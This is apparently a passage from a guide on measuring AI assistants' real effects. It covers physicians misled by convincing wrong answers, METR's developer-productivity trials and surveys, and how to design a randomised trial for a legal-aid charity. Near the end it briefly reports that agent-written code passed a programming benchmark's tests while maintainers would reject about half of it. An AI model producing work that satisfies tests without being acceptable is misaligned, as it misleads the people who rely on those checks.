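Trained users' answers can retain more of a model's accuracy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with an assistant called CORA. It runs on Llama-4 Scout, a newer model than those in the British study, and searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports for sources to cite. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

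Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was right on about seven in eight of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so the physicians seem to have made most of the improvement available to them. The test was easier for them than the one Bean and colleagues gave the public, because CORA received the whole question and nobody could leave out a symptom. Some physicians may also have improved just by looking at a question twice. The study had no group that took a second look without CORA, so it can't separate that from the effect of the advice.

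The physicians mainly had trouble with wrong answers that looked well supported. In 48 decisions, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but gave it up in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Apparent support helped when CORA was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's in 77% of cases when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when they thought none did.

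These numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, they suggest that two assistants with the same accuracy could affect their users differently if one makes more convincing mistakes. Evaluators who grade answers should therefore record both how many are wrong and how believable the wrong ones are.

Experts do not always benefit from AI assistance either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

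None of these experiments measures health outcomes. A participant who chose the emergency department did not have to get there, wait, or see a doctor who might have found the right diagnosis anyway. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone reading about them, but may be too frightened or ill to describe them well. Trials with real patients are needed to find out whether better choices lead to better health.

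### When a grade is enough

How well a grade of the output can stand in for the outcome depends on what has to happen between the two. The grade comes close to measuring the outcome itself when no person is involved, as when software converts a file or a checker accepts a proof. But when a person has to supply information, choose among suggestions or act on advice, the grade measures what the assistant can do if that person does their part well.

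The grade is more useful when the person using the output can tell good output from bad. A developer can run the code, and a dermatologist can catch many mistakes, but someone with an unfamiliar pain often has no way to check. The charity could test its advisers by inserting a wrong regulation or a false date into some drafts for old cases and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. If they miss half, the lawyer's grades for unedited drafts matter a great deal, because the errors they miss will reach the tribunal.

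Even when the drafts are good and the advisers careful, another factor, such as missing evidence, may limit how many appeals succeed. The charity handles 3,200 appeals a year and wins 60% of them, so it loses 1,280. Suppose a manager reads a random sample of 100 lost cases and finds that 80 failed because medical evidence was missing. If that sample is typical, perfect letters could win at most a fifth of the lost appeals, or 256 a year, which would raise the win rate to 68%. The true gain would be smaller, since some of those 256 would have failed even with perfect letters.

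## Perceived and measured time savings

If better letters can win only a few more appeals, the charity may still want the assistant because it saves time. Advisers who finish each letter sooner could take on more clients. The easiest way to measure the time saved is to ask advisers how much faster they work with the assistant. Such self-reports, which are people's own estimates of how much the assistant helped, can be wrong even when people seem well placed to give them. When researchers tested the estimates of experienced programmers, the programmers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

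### The METR trial

In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that these developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and that the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

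Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. The 246 completed tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, took an average of two hours each.

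The developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, which matters because some earlier experiments counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, since the code may be wordier or a developer may split one job into three.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected on average that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed it had cut the time to 80 minutes. Allowing AI actually raised it to 119 minutes, a 19% increase with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, averaging 61 minutes among 34 economists and 62 among 54 machine learning specialists.

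The developers noted how long they spent on each task, both before and after another programmer reviewed the code. These notes are also self-reports, but easier ones, because the developers had to say only how long a task took, not how long it would have taken under other conditions. They usually recorded their screens as well. Where METR could compare the two, it found a slowdown of 25% from the recordings and 24% from the notes.

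A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%, because by chance the tasks that allowed AI were somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 for tasks that allowed AI and 0 for the rest, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI, and *ε* is the variation left over. Allowing AI then changes the time by a proportion of *e*^*β* − 1, so the 19% slowdown corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17.

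The developers' predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They could tell longer tasks from shorter ones, even though they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took.

### Why these developers were slower

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks, and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on kinds of work they had often done before. The projects were large and old, and the AI sometimes edited the wrong part of a file. Much of what the developers knew was not written down, such as why an odd-looking line was needed for compatibility with older software. The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its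 suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code.

The fifth explanation is over-optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. The developers' mistaken belief that AI was saving them time may therefore have caused some of the slowdown.

METR found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used models that were leading at the time. Reviewers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. The slowdown also did not depend on developers abandoning awkward tasks, since those who finished all their tasks still took 21% longer with AI.

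The evidence on the other ten explanations was unclear. One is that AI tempted developers to do more than the task required. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the work, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code may not do more. Developers who said their tasks had grown in this way also slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right. All these comparisons between groups use small samples, and METR treats them as suggestive.

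### Objections to the trial

Sixteen people is a small sample. The interval nearly reaches zero, and it widened somewhat when METR accounted for random variation in which developers took part as well as in how long their tasks took. Developers who depend on AI may also have avoided a study in which they couldn't use it for half of their tasks.

The setting was also unusual, because the participants were experts working on mature code with strict standards, and METR asked them to break up any task longer than two hours. Becker and colleagues agree that the same tools could have sped up people who were starting a new project or navigating unfamiliar code.

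The programmer Simon Willison argues that the trial mainly shows how long it takes to learn to program with AI. He points out that a quarter of the participants got faster, and that one of the best performers was among the most experienced with Cursor. METR had checked for signs of learning and found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. The slowdown was also similar when it excluded each developer's first eight tasks with AI.

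METR's study initially identified one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. The group's results therefore no longer provide evidence of a learning curve, though two people are too few to rule one out.

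The developers gave their final estimate of the time saved once, for the whole study, so some of the error may come from averaging many tasks from memory. This can't be the main cause, because they had made nearly the same error when they forecast the tasks one at a time.

METR worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were useless. METR (2025) later described a debate over whether to announce that AI had slowed these developers down or to stress only the gap between what they expected and what happened. It published both findings. The slowdown is best read as a finding about early-2025 tools used by experts. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought newer tools were probably speeding developers up, although its second experiment gave only weak evidence of how much.

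The gap between belief and measurement may last longer, since it depends on people as well as on tools. But METR knows of no other study that has collected both a survey and a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, so a manager has little basis for subtracting 40 percentage points from the time savings that staff report.

### Why people misjudge the saving

To estimate how much time an assistant saved, a person has to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and that guess may be wrong. They may also overlook the time they spent writing requests, waiting and checking answers, or assume that the work took less time because it felt easier.

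In one experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one group of people predicted how long 24 simple tasks would take, both alone and with an AI chatbot, and another group did the tasks. The tasks included adding two numbers, naming Olympic medallists and summarising a text.

| | Average prediction | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
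| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated well how long the tasks took without help, so a failure to imagine working without AI does not explain this error. That failure may still matter for jobs that last days or for people who have not worked unaided in a year, which these experiments did not cover. General optimism about help does not explain the error either, because people expected assistance from another person to save only about 11 seconds.

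People's mistake was to underestimate how long a task would take with AI. Writing the request took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the entire task to take. They then needed another 38 seconds to deal with the answer. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

This fits the idea that people overlook the time they spend on the AI itself. So do the recordings from the METR trial, in which developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. But neither study asked people to estimate these steps separately, so nobody has shown that these are the steps people overlook.

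The evidence that effort misleads people is less direct. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people. Overall, those using AI took as long as those working alone, yet they rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that this difference may help explain why people overestimate the time saved. They found that work can feel easier without taking less time, but did not test whether people mistake saved effort for saved time. In the METR trial, some developers said that AI made the work feel easier and others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, perhaps because they liked working that way even if it was slower.

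People may not correct this error with experience. In another experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were more inclined to believe it was faster. This was a single session, and someone who uses an assistant every day for a year may learn more. Still, the charity should not assume its advisers' estimates will become accurate with practice. It would do better to have them record how long each letter takes, then calculate the difference itself.

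### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate the benefit, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks cheap.

Suppose an analyst works a 40-hour week. Before she has AI, she completes ten four-hour tasks, each worth 4 points to her employer, so her week is worth 40 points. AI doesn't speed up those tasks, but it lets her build an interactive dashboard in two hours instead of 20. She now does nine of the old tasks and builds two dashboards worth 3 points each.

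Her speed gain compares how long her current tasks would take without the assistant with how long they take now. Without it, the nine old tasks would take 36 hours and the dashboards 40, for a total of 76. She now does them all in 40 hours, so she is 1.9 times as fast. Her value gain is the increase in what her whole week is worth. The nine tasks are worth 36 points and the dashboards 6, which brings her week to 42 points, up 5% from 40. If a survey asks how much faster AI makes her, she can truthfully say almost twice as fast.

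In a note on this problem, METR (2026) adds a third measure, the speed gain on the tasks a person used to do. For the analyst it is 1.0, meaning no gain, since AI does nothing for her ten original tasks. METR shows that under some simplifying assumptions the three measures always come in the same order:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

With AI, the analyst could still do her old ten tasks and produce 40 points, so anything she switches to should be worth at least that much. This sets the lower limit. Before AI, she could have divided her time to produce a smaller version of her new week, with 1/1.9 of everything in it. That would have been worth about 22 points, so she was right to prefer her old week, which was worth 40. Her old week was therefore worth at least 1/1.9 of her new one, and the value gain cannot exceed a factor of 1.9.

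In METR's examples, an engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of each. AI speeds up only the pull requests.

| Example | Speed gain, old tasks | Value gain | Speed gain, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
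| Analyst who starts building dashboards | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Engineer, pull requests twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Engineer, pull requests five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |

When AI speeds up a task only moderately, the three measures give similar results, so it hardly matters which one an evaluator uses. They differ more when AI drastically cuts the time a task takes. METR notes that AI agents can now complete some software projects that used to take days or weeks, so such large reductions are becoming more common. It uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. The analyst's dashboards are an example.

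The ordering also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task, which the METR trial gives reason to doubt. If the analyst thinks a dashboard takes two hours when it takes four, she has time for only eight of her old tasks. Her week is then worth 38 points, less than before she had AI, even though her speed gain is still 1.8.

Estimates for whole economies can have the same problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%, on the basis that people regularly use it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and do that work five times as fast. METR thinks this is probably too high. A translator may finish the paragraphs she gives to Claude in a fifth of the time, but she probably picks the ones that suit it, and the rest of her translating may be no faster.

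METR (2026) examined records of seven of its technical workers' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with the agent would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher responsible calls these figures a soft upper limit on the true gain, since few people create ten times as much value with the agent.

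Counts of output also overstate the gain from AI. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation.

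### A survey that asks about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked one question about speed and three about value. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

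The median speed gain was 3x, and the median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. A smaller gain in value than in speed is expected, though METR had thought the difference would be larger.

The survey has several built-in checks. For example, someone who says that without AI they would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value. Answers to the different value questions correlated moderately, but answers to these two disagreed more than METR had expected. METR dropped 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers had too many contradictions or other signs of carelessness.

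Estimates can agree with each other and still be wrong. Developers in the 2025 trial forecast a 24% time saving and later reported 20%, but measurements showed that they were slower with AI. In the survey, the median respondent retrospectively put the value gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times. This matches the developers' forecast from about the same time, since taking 24% less time means working about 1.3 times as fast.

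METR therefore also compared answers with other evidence. It examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match what it knew of AI agents. A fifth person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of the output more than its value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

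METR's employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more realistic, but it may have made them too pessimistic. Their work may also differ from other people's.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR gives this figure little weight. Nobody actually had to give up any salary, the answers varied enormously, and the employer receives much of the benefit of an employee's extra work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually interested in AI.

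Its main advice for such surveys is to define the gain as value, in words that respondents can't easily mistake for speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers in preference to the workers themselves. It also recommends a shorter questionnaire, because many respondents got tired of this one. More boldly, it suggests taking AI tools away for a month from some of the people who name a price for giving them up, so that the question isn't hypothetical. The charity could start by asking team leaders how many more clients each adviser now helps, then check their answers against the case records.

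### Where the saved time goes

People who do save time may not use it to produce more. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, analysed a representative survey of 5,512 South Korean workers, funded by the Bank of Korea and conducted in May and June 2025. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list and said how AI had changed the hours each one took. They also gave their current volume of output for each task, with their output before AI set at 100.

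Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half reported little or no saving. The time people saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008).

Suh and Oh conclude that workers take most of the saved time as leisure on the job. They finish the same work sooner and take longer breaks, or work at an easier pace. This makes sense for salaried staff with a fixed amount to do, who gain little from finishing early if they are then given another task. But the survey figures support only a weaker version of the claim. The share of working hours that AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, while a saving of 3.8% is about an hour and a half. Leisure seems to account for about a third of the saved time.

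The near-zero correlation also needs some caution because both numbers are self-reported. If people misjudge the time they save as badly as they did in the experiments, random errors will hide part of any real link between time saved and output. The output question was about volume, so it would miss workers who used the extra time to do the same amount of work better. More than a third of AI users reported that their output had fallen, often because they were not yet used to the tools, so the relationship may change as they learn.

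Extra leisure still benefits the people who get it. Workers who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even when Suh and Oh compared people with the same change in output. Saving an additional 10% of working time was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Contented workers may answer every question more positively, so AI may not have caused the whole rise. But if an adviser finishes her letters early and has time for a break, the charity can count that as a gain for its staff even if it handles no more appeals, as long as it does not also count the same hours as extra help for its clients.

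## Designing a study: the outcome, the comparison and the sample

An assistant can save advisers time without helping clients win more appeals, so the charity has to decide which effect to measure before it plans a study. That choice affects the rest of the design, including whom to compare with whom and how many cases to collect.

### Choosing the outcome

Clients, advisers and funders may want different things from the same assistant. Clients want a favourable decision, advisers may want less typing, and funders may want the charity to help more people for the same money. Suppose the charity puts clients first and chooses as its main outcome the share of accepted clients who win their appeal within nine months.

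This measure covers every accepted client and counts a dropped case as a loss, so advisers cannot raise the figure by abandoning weak cases. It leaves out people whom advisers turn away at the start, so the charity should accept cases before deciding which ones get the assistant, and should count refusals separately.

The nine-month limit fixes a date for the results but excludes later decisions. The charity eventually wins 60% of its appeals, but suppose it wins only 46% within nine months. An assistant that only gets letters out sooner could raise that 46% without changing any decision. Clients do benefit from getting their money earlier, but the charity also needs the final decisions to tell faster wins from extra ones. For outcomes that take years, evaluators sometimes use a surrogate, an early measure in place of the late one, but they need evidence that it predicts the late outcome.

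A short study can also mistake people's first reaction to a tool for its lasting effect. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 employees of 66 large firms for six months. Half of the employees, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Weekly use in that half peaked at 55% when they first got it and settled at around 37% in the last two months. A tool's drawbacks may also outlast its benefits. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites an analysis of 807 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. Development sped up a lot at first and then slowed again, but the code stayed more complex.

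The charity also has to choose whether to measure a single letter, an adviser, an office or the whole organisation. A gain at one level may not reach the next. For example, an adviser who drafts letters twice as fast may create a queue for the colleague who checks them. Dillon and colleagues found that regular Copilot users spent 31% less time on email but no less time in meetings, even though people used it most in meetings. Shortening a meeting requires colleagues' agreement, while people can answer email faster on their own. The researchers tracked activity in Microsoft's programs without seeing the content, so they could not tell whether anyone's work improved.

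Before the study starts, the charity should list the harms it will count. For an assistant that drafts appeals, these might include false statements sent to the tribunal, disclosure of medical details that a client wanted kept private, and hours that colleagues spend on corrections. Without such a list, the charity could easily record only the measures that the assistant was supposed to improve.

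The charity should then publish its main outcome, the deadline and the planned analysis in advance, with a date, so that no one can later pick whichever outcome looks best by chance. If it tested 20 unrelated outcomes of an assistant that had no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

### Choosing what to randomise

The easiest study to run compares people who chose to use AI with people who chose not to. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites a two-year study of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, at a large IT organisation, where the developers who used it were already more active than the others before it was introduced. Randomisation keeps such existing differences from biasing the comparison, but the evaluator still has to choose what to randomise.

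Randomising tasks gives the most comparisons for the money. Each of the charity's 40 advisers would handle some cases with the assistant and some without, so differences between advisers largely cancel out. The main problem is that advisers carry over what they learn from the assistant. An adviser who has seen it flag a missing doctor's report in ten cases will probably start looking for missing reports in unassisted cases. Advisers may also use the time they save on assisted cases to do more work on unassisted ones. Either way, the unassisted cases improve too, and the study underestimates the benefit.

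Randomising people confines those lessons to one group and suits tools that change how someone organises a whole day. But people may not use a tool they are given, or may get one they were supposed to do without. In the Copilot study, the average employee with a licence used Copilot in 41% of weeks, and the averages for individual firms ranged from 6% to 75%. Some employees in the comparison group got licences anyway.

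Dropping the people who ignored the tool undoes the randomisation, because keen users differ from reluctant ones. Dillon and colleagues therefore compared everyone as assigned, whether or not they used Copilot, and found that a licence saved 1.3 hours a week on email. To estimate the saving for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, they in effect divided this by the difference between the two groups in the share of regular users, and got 3.6 hours. This attributes the whole effect to regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should use the 1.3 hours, since some of her staff won't use the tool much either.

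Close colleagues share templates, prompts and sometimes passwords, which is a reason to randomise whole teams. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match how effects spread between people. Team trials can also detect changes that nobody can make alone, such as shorter meetings. The typical employee in the Copilot study had only one close colleague with access, so the study could show little about what happens when a whole department changes. The drawback of team trials is that most organisations have few teams. If the charity has four offices and gives the assistant to two of them at random, there is a one in three chance that its two best offices end up in the same group.

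People who already depend on AI may refuse to work without it, whichever unit the evaluator chooses. The charity can avoid this by running its trial before it offers the assistant to everyone, because advisers who have never had it give up nothing by waiting.

### Comparing early with late adopters

A charity that has promised the assistant to all its offices can still randomise when each one gets it. Suppose the northern office starts in January and the southern office in July. In January to June, the north's win rate is 51%, up from 44% in the previous half-year. The south's rises from 47% to 50% over the same period without the assistant. The north gained 7 points and the south 3, so the estimated effect is 4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels, so it allows for the south having had easier cases all along.

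It depends on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the assistant both offices would have improved by the same 3 points. Nobody can observe whether that is true. It is doubtful when managers choose the start dates, because they may start with a struggling office that was about to recover anyway. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) showed that if the dates are random, the standard calculation will, on average, correctly estimate a particular weighted average of the effects. With only two offices, chance could still produce a large error.

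The method also assumes that offices don't change their behaviour before they get the assistant. If southern advisers hold back difficult cases until July, their win rate rises before the assistant arrives and the north's gain looks smaller than it is. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) describes a way to test how much a result depends on both assumptions at once.

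When groups adopt at several dates, the standard calculation can be badly wrong because it may compare new adopters with groups that already have the assistant. Suppose the assistant raises an office's win rate by 2 points in the first six months and by another 4 in the next six, as advisers learn to use it, and nothing else changes. If the north office adopts in January and the south in July, the south gains 2 points from July to December while the north gains 4. Using the north as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 2 − 4 = −2 points, although the assistant helped both offices. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) describes the usual remedy for such "forbidden comparisons", which Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed in 2021. It splits the data into simple before-and-after comparisons, each between new adopters and groups that have not adopted yet. No comparison group remains once everyone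 has the assistant, so a staggered rollout can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the last group's wait.

Analysts usually check for parallel trends by looking at the period before adoption, but passing that check is weaker evidence than it seems. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether an online consultation system changed how many antibiotics doctors prescribed. In the year before the late adopters started, their prescribing did not clearly depart from the comparison group's (a difference of 0.4 items per 1,000 patients a month, 95% interval −0.3 to 1.1). Yet when the analysis allowed that slight drift to continue in a straight line, the system's estimated effect was no longer significant in any period.

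The main advantage of this design is its scale. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used it to study AI coding tools at 718 firms, using records of 300 million work events, a scale no trial has approached. But the firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the results depend on parallel trends in a way that results from a randomised rollout would not.

### Working out the sample size

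The charity now needs to know how many cases it takes to detect an effect worth having. Suppose it would renew the licence for a rise of 5 percentage points. With *n* cases in each group and a win rate of *p*, the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true difference *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* and rounding up slightly gives

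*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

With *p* = 0.46 and *d* = 0.05, this comes to about 1,590 cases per group, so the charity's 3,200 cases a year are just enough if it randomises cases. A wrong guess about the win rate would make little difference, since a rate of 60% would require 1,536 cases per group. The size of the effect matters far more. To detect a rise of 3 points instead of 5, the charity would need about 4,400 cases per group, which would take nearly three years.

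If the charity randomises advisers, cases handled by the same adviser tend to end alike, so each additional case adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per adviser and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same adviser. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, and means only that advisers' underlying win rates typically differ from the average by about 7 points. But with 80 cases each, the factor is 1 + 79 × 0.02 = 2.58. The charity would then need about 4,100 cases per group, which means about 103 advisers in all, and it has 40.

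Running the trial for longer would help only a little. With 40 advisers, a one-year trial could detect a rise of about 8 points, and a two-year trial a rise of about 7. Even with unlimited cases, it could not detect a rise smaller than about 6 points, because the charity would know each adviser's win rate exactly but would still have only 20 advisers in each group. The charity would do better to recruit other charities, or to compare each adviser's results with her own record from before the trial, which removes some of the difference between advisers.

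These figures also help the charity choose between randomising cases and randomising advisers. If advisers carry lessons over between cases and this shrinks the measured benefit from 5 points to 4, randomising cases requires about 2,500 cases per group, still well below the 4,100 needed when randomising advisers. Randomising advisers would need fewer cases only if carry-over reduced the measured benefit by more than a third. Carry-over would still make the estimate too low, and the charity should say so when it reports the result.

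Patchy use is a bigger problem because it shrinks the measured difference between the groups. In *Dear Diary* (2024), a workplace trial of AI coding tools, a quarter of the group with the tool said they never used it, and a quarter of the comparison group tried generative AI anyway. The two groups' rates of use therefore differed by only 50 percentage points. The trial found no significant effect on developers' recorded activity, but it had only a 6% chance (a power of 0.06) of detecting an effect on the amount of code changed. If use at the charity were equally mixed, a 5-point benefit for users would appear as 2.5 points, and the charity would need four times as many cases to detect it.

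| Outcome | What the charity randomises | Effect to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-quality score | Cases | 0.3 standard deviations | 180 |
| Appeals won | Cases | 5 points | 1,600 |
| Appeals won | Advisers | 5 points | 4,100 |
| Appeals won | Cases | 3 points | 4,400 |
| Appeals won, with half the intended difference in use | Cases | 2.5 points | 6,400 |

The first row shows why so many evaluators measure outputs. For a score, the formula becomes 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations (the usual spread of the scores), so an effect of 0.3 gives 16/0.3², or about 180. A 5-point rise in appeals won is only 0.1 standard deviations, and the effect on letters is likely to be larger because the assistant changes them directly. The charity could collect enough letters in about six weeks, but for appeals it would need a year of cases and then a nine-month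 wait.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. At that level, the charity would need about 2,650 cases per group. The stricter level makes sense for a finding that governments may base rules on, but a charity deciding on a one-year licence can reasonably accept more risk of error.

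A study too small to settle the question can still be useful if it records what people do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recorded which parts of a laboratory procedure participants completed and how they interacted with the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another. The charity could watch five advisers use the assistant for a week to learn whether they check its citations, which would help it decide what to measure in the full trial.

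### How METR's second experiment broke down

In its first trial, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. To find out whether newer tools had changed this, it began a similar experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects, and METR again chose at random which tasks allowed AI.

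When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), people still posted claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost.

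METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

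Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours alone. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three, so it saves 21.5% overall. If she withholds those three tasks from the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%. Even perfect randomisation of the remaining seven would not correct this, because randomisation makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit.

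Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI was too low. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. Measuring only time misses these differences.

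METR concludes that its figures probably understate how much AI sped these developers up. That seems right, because the missing developers and tasks were those expected to benefit most from AI, but the size of the understatement is much less clear. Developers in the first trial expected AI to save them a lot of time, and it slowed them down, so AI may have helped less on some of the withheld tasks than developers expected.

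### What METR tried next

METR listed six ways to continue the research and named some of the drawbacks in the table. The other drawbacks follow from the designs.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people agree to work without AI | Higher pay costs more, and a short study misses slow effects |
| Records of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomised comparison |
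| Questionnaires | Researchers can ask about value as well as speed | People misjudge how they would have done without AI |
| One fixed task for everyone | Participants can't withhold tasks | The task may be unlike their usual work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need to recruit people | Results do not show how much people gain |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI throughout | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More developers refuse, and the study needs more of them |

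METR had already tried the second remedy when it analyzed its staff's Claude Code sessions, using a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. When METR checked 34 of these estimates against people's estimates, they were usually within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a 20% saving from a 40% one. The person with the largest estimated saving kept more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so the trials may have missed part of the benefit of running several agents at once.

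METR (2026) tried the questionnaire remedy in its survey of technical workers. Its work on AI agents showed why testing agents alone is a poor way to measure what people gain. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the code that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, even though it passed the benchmark's tests.

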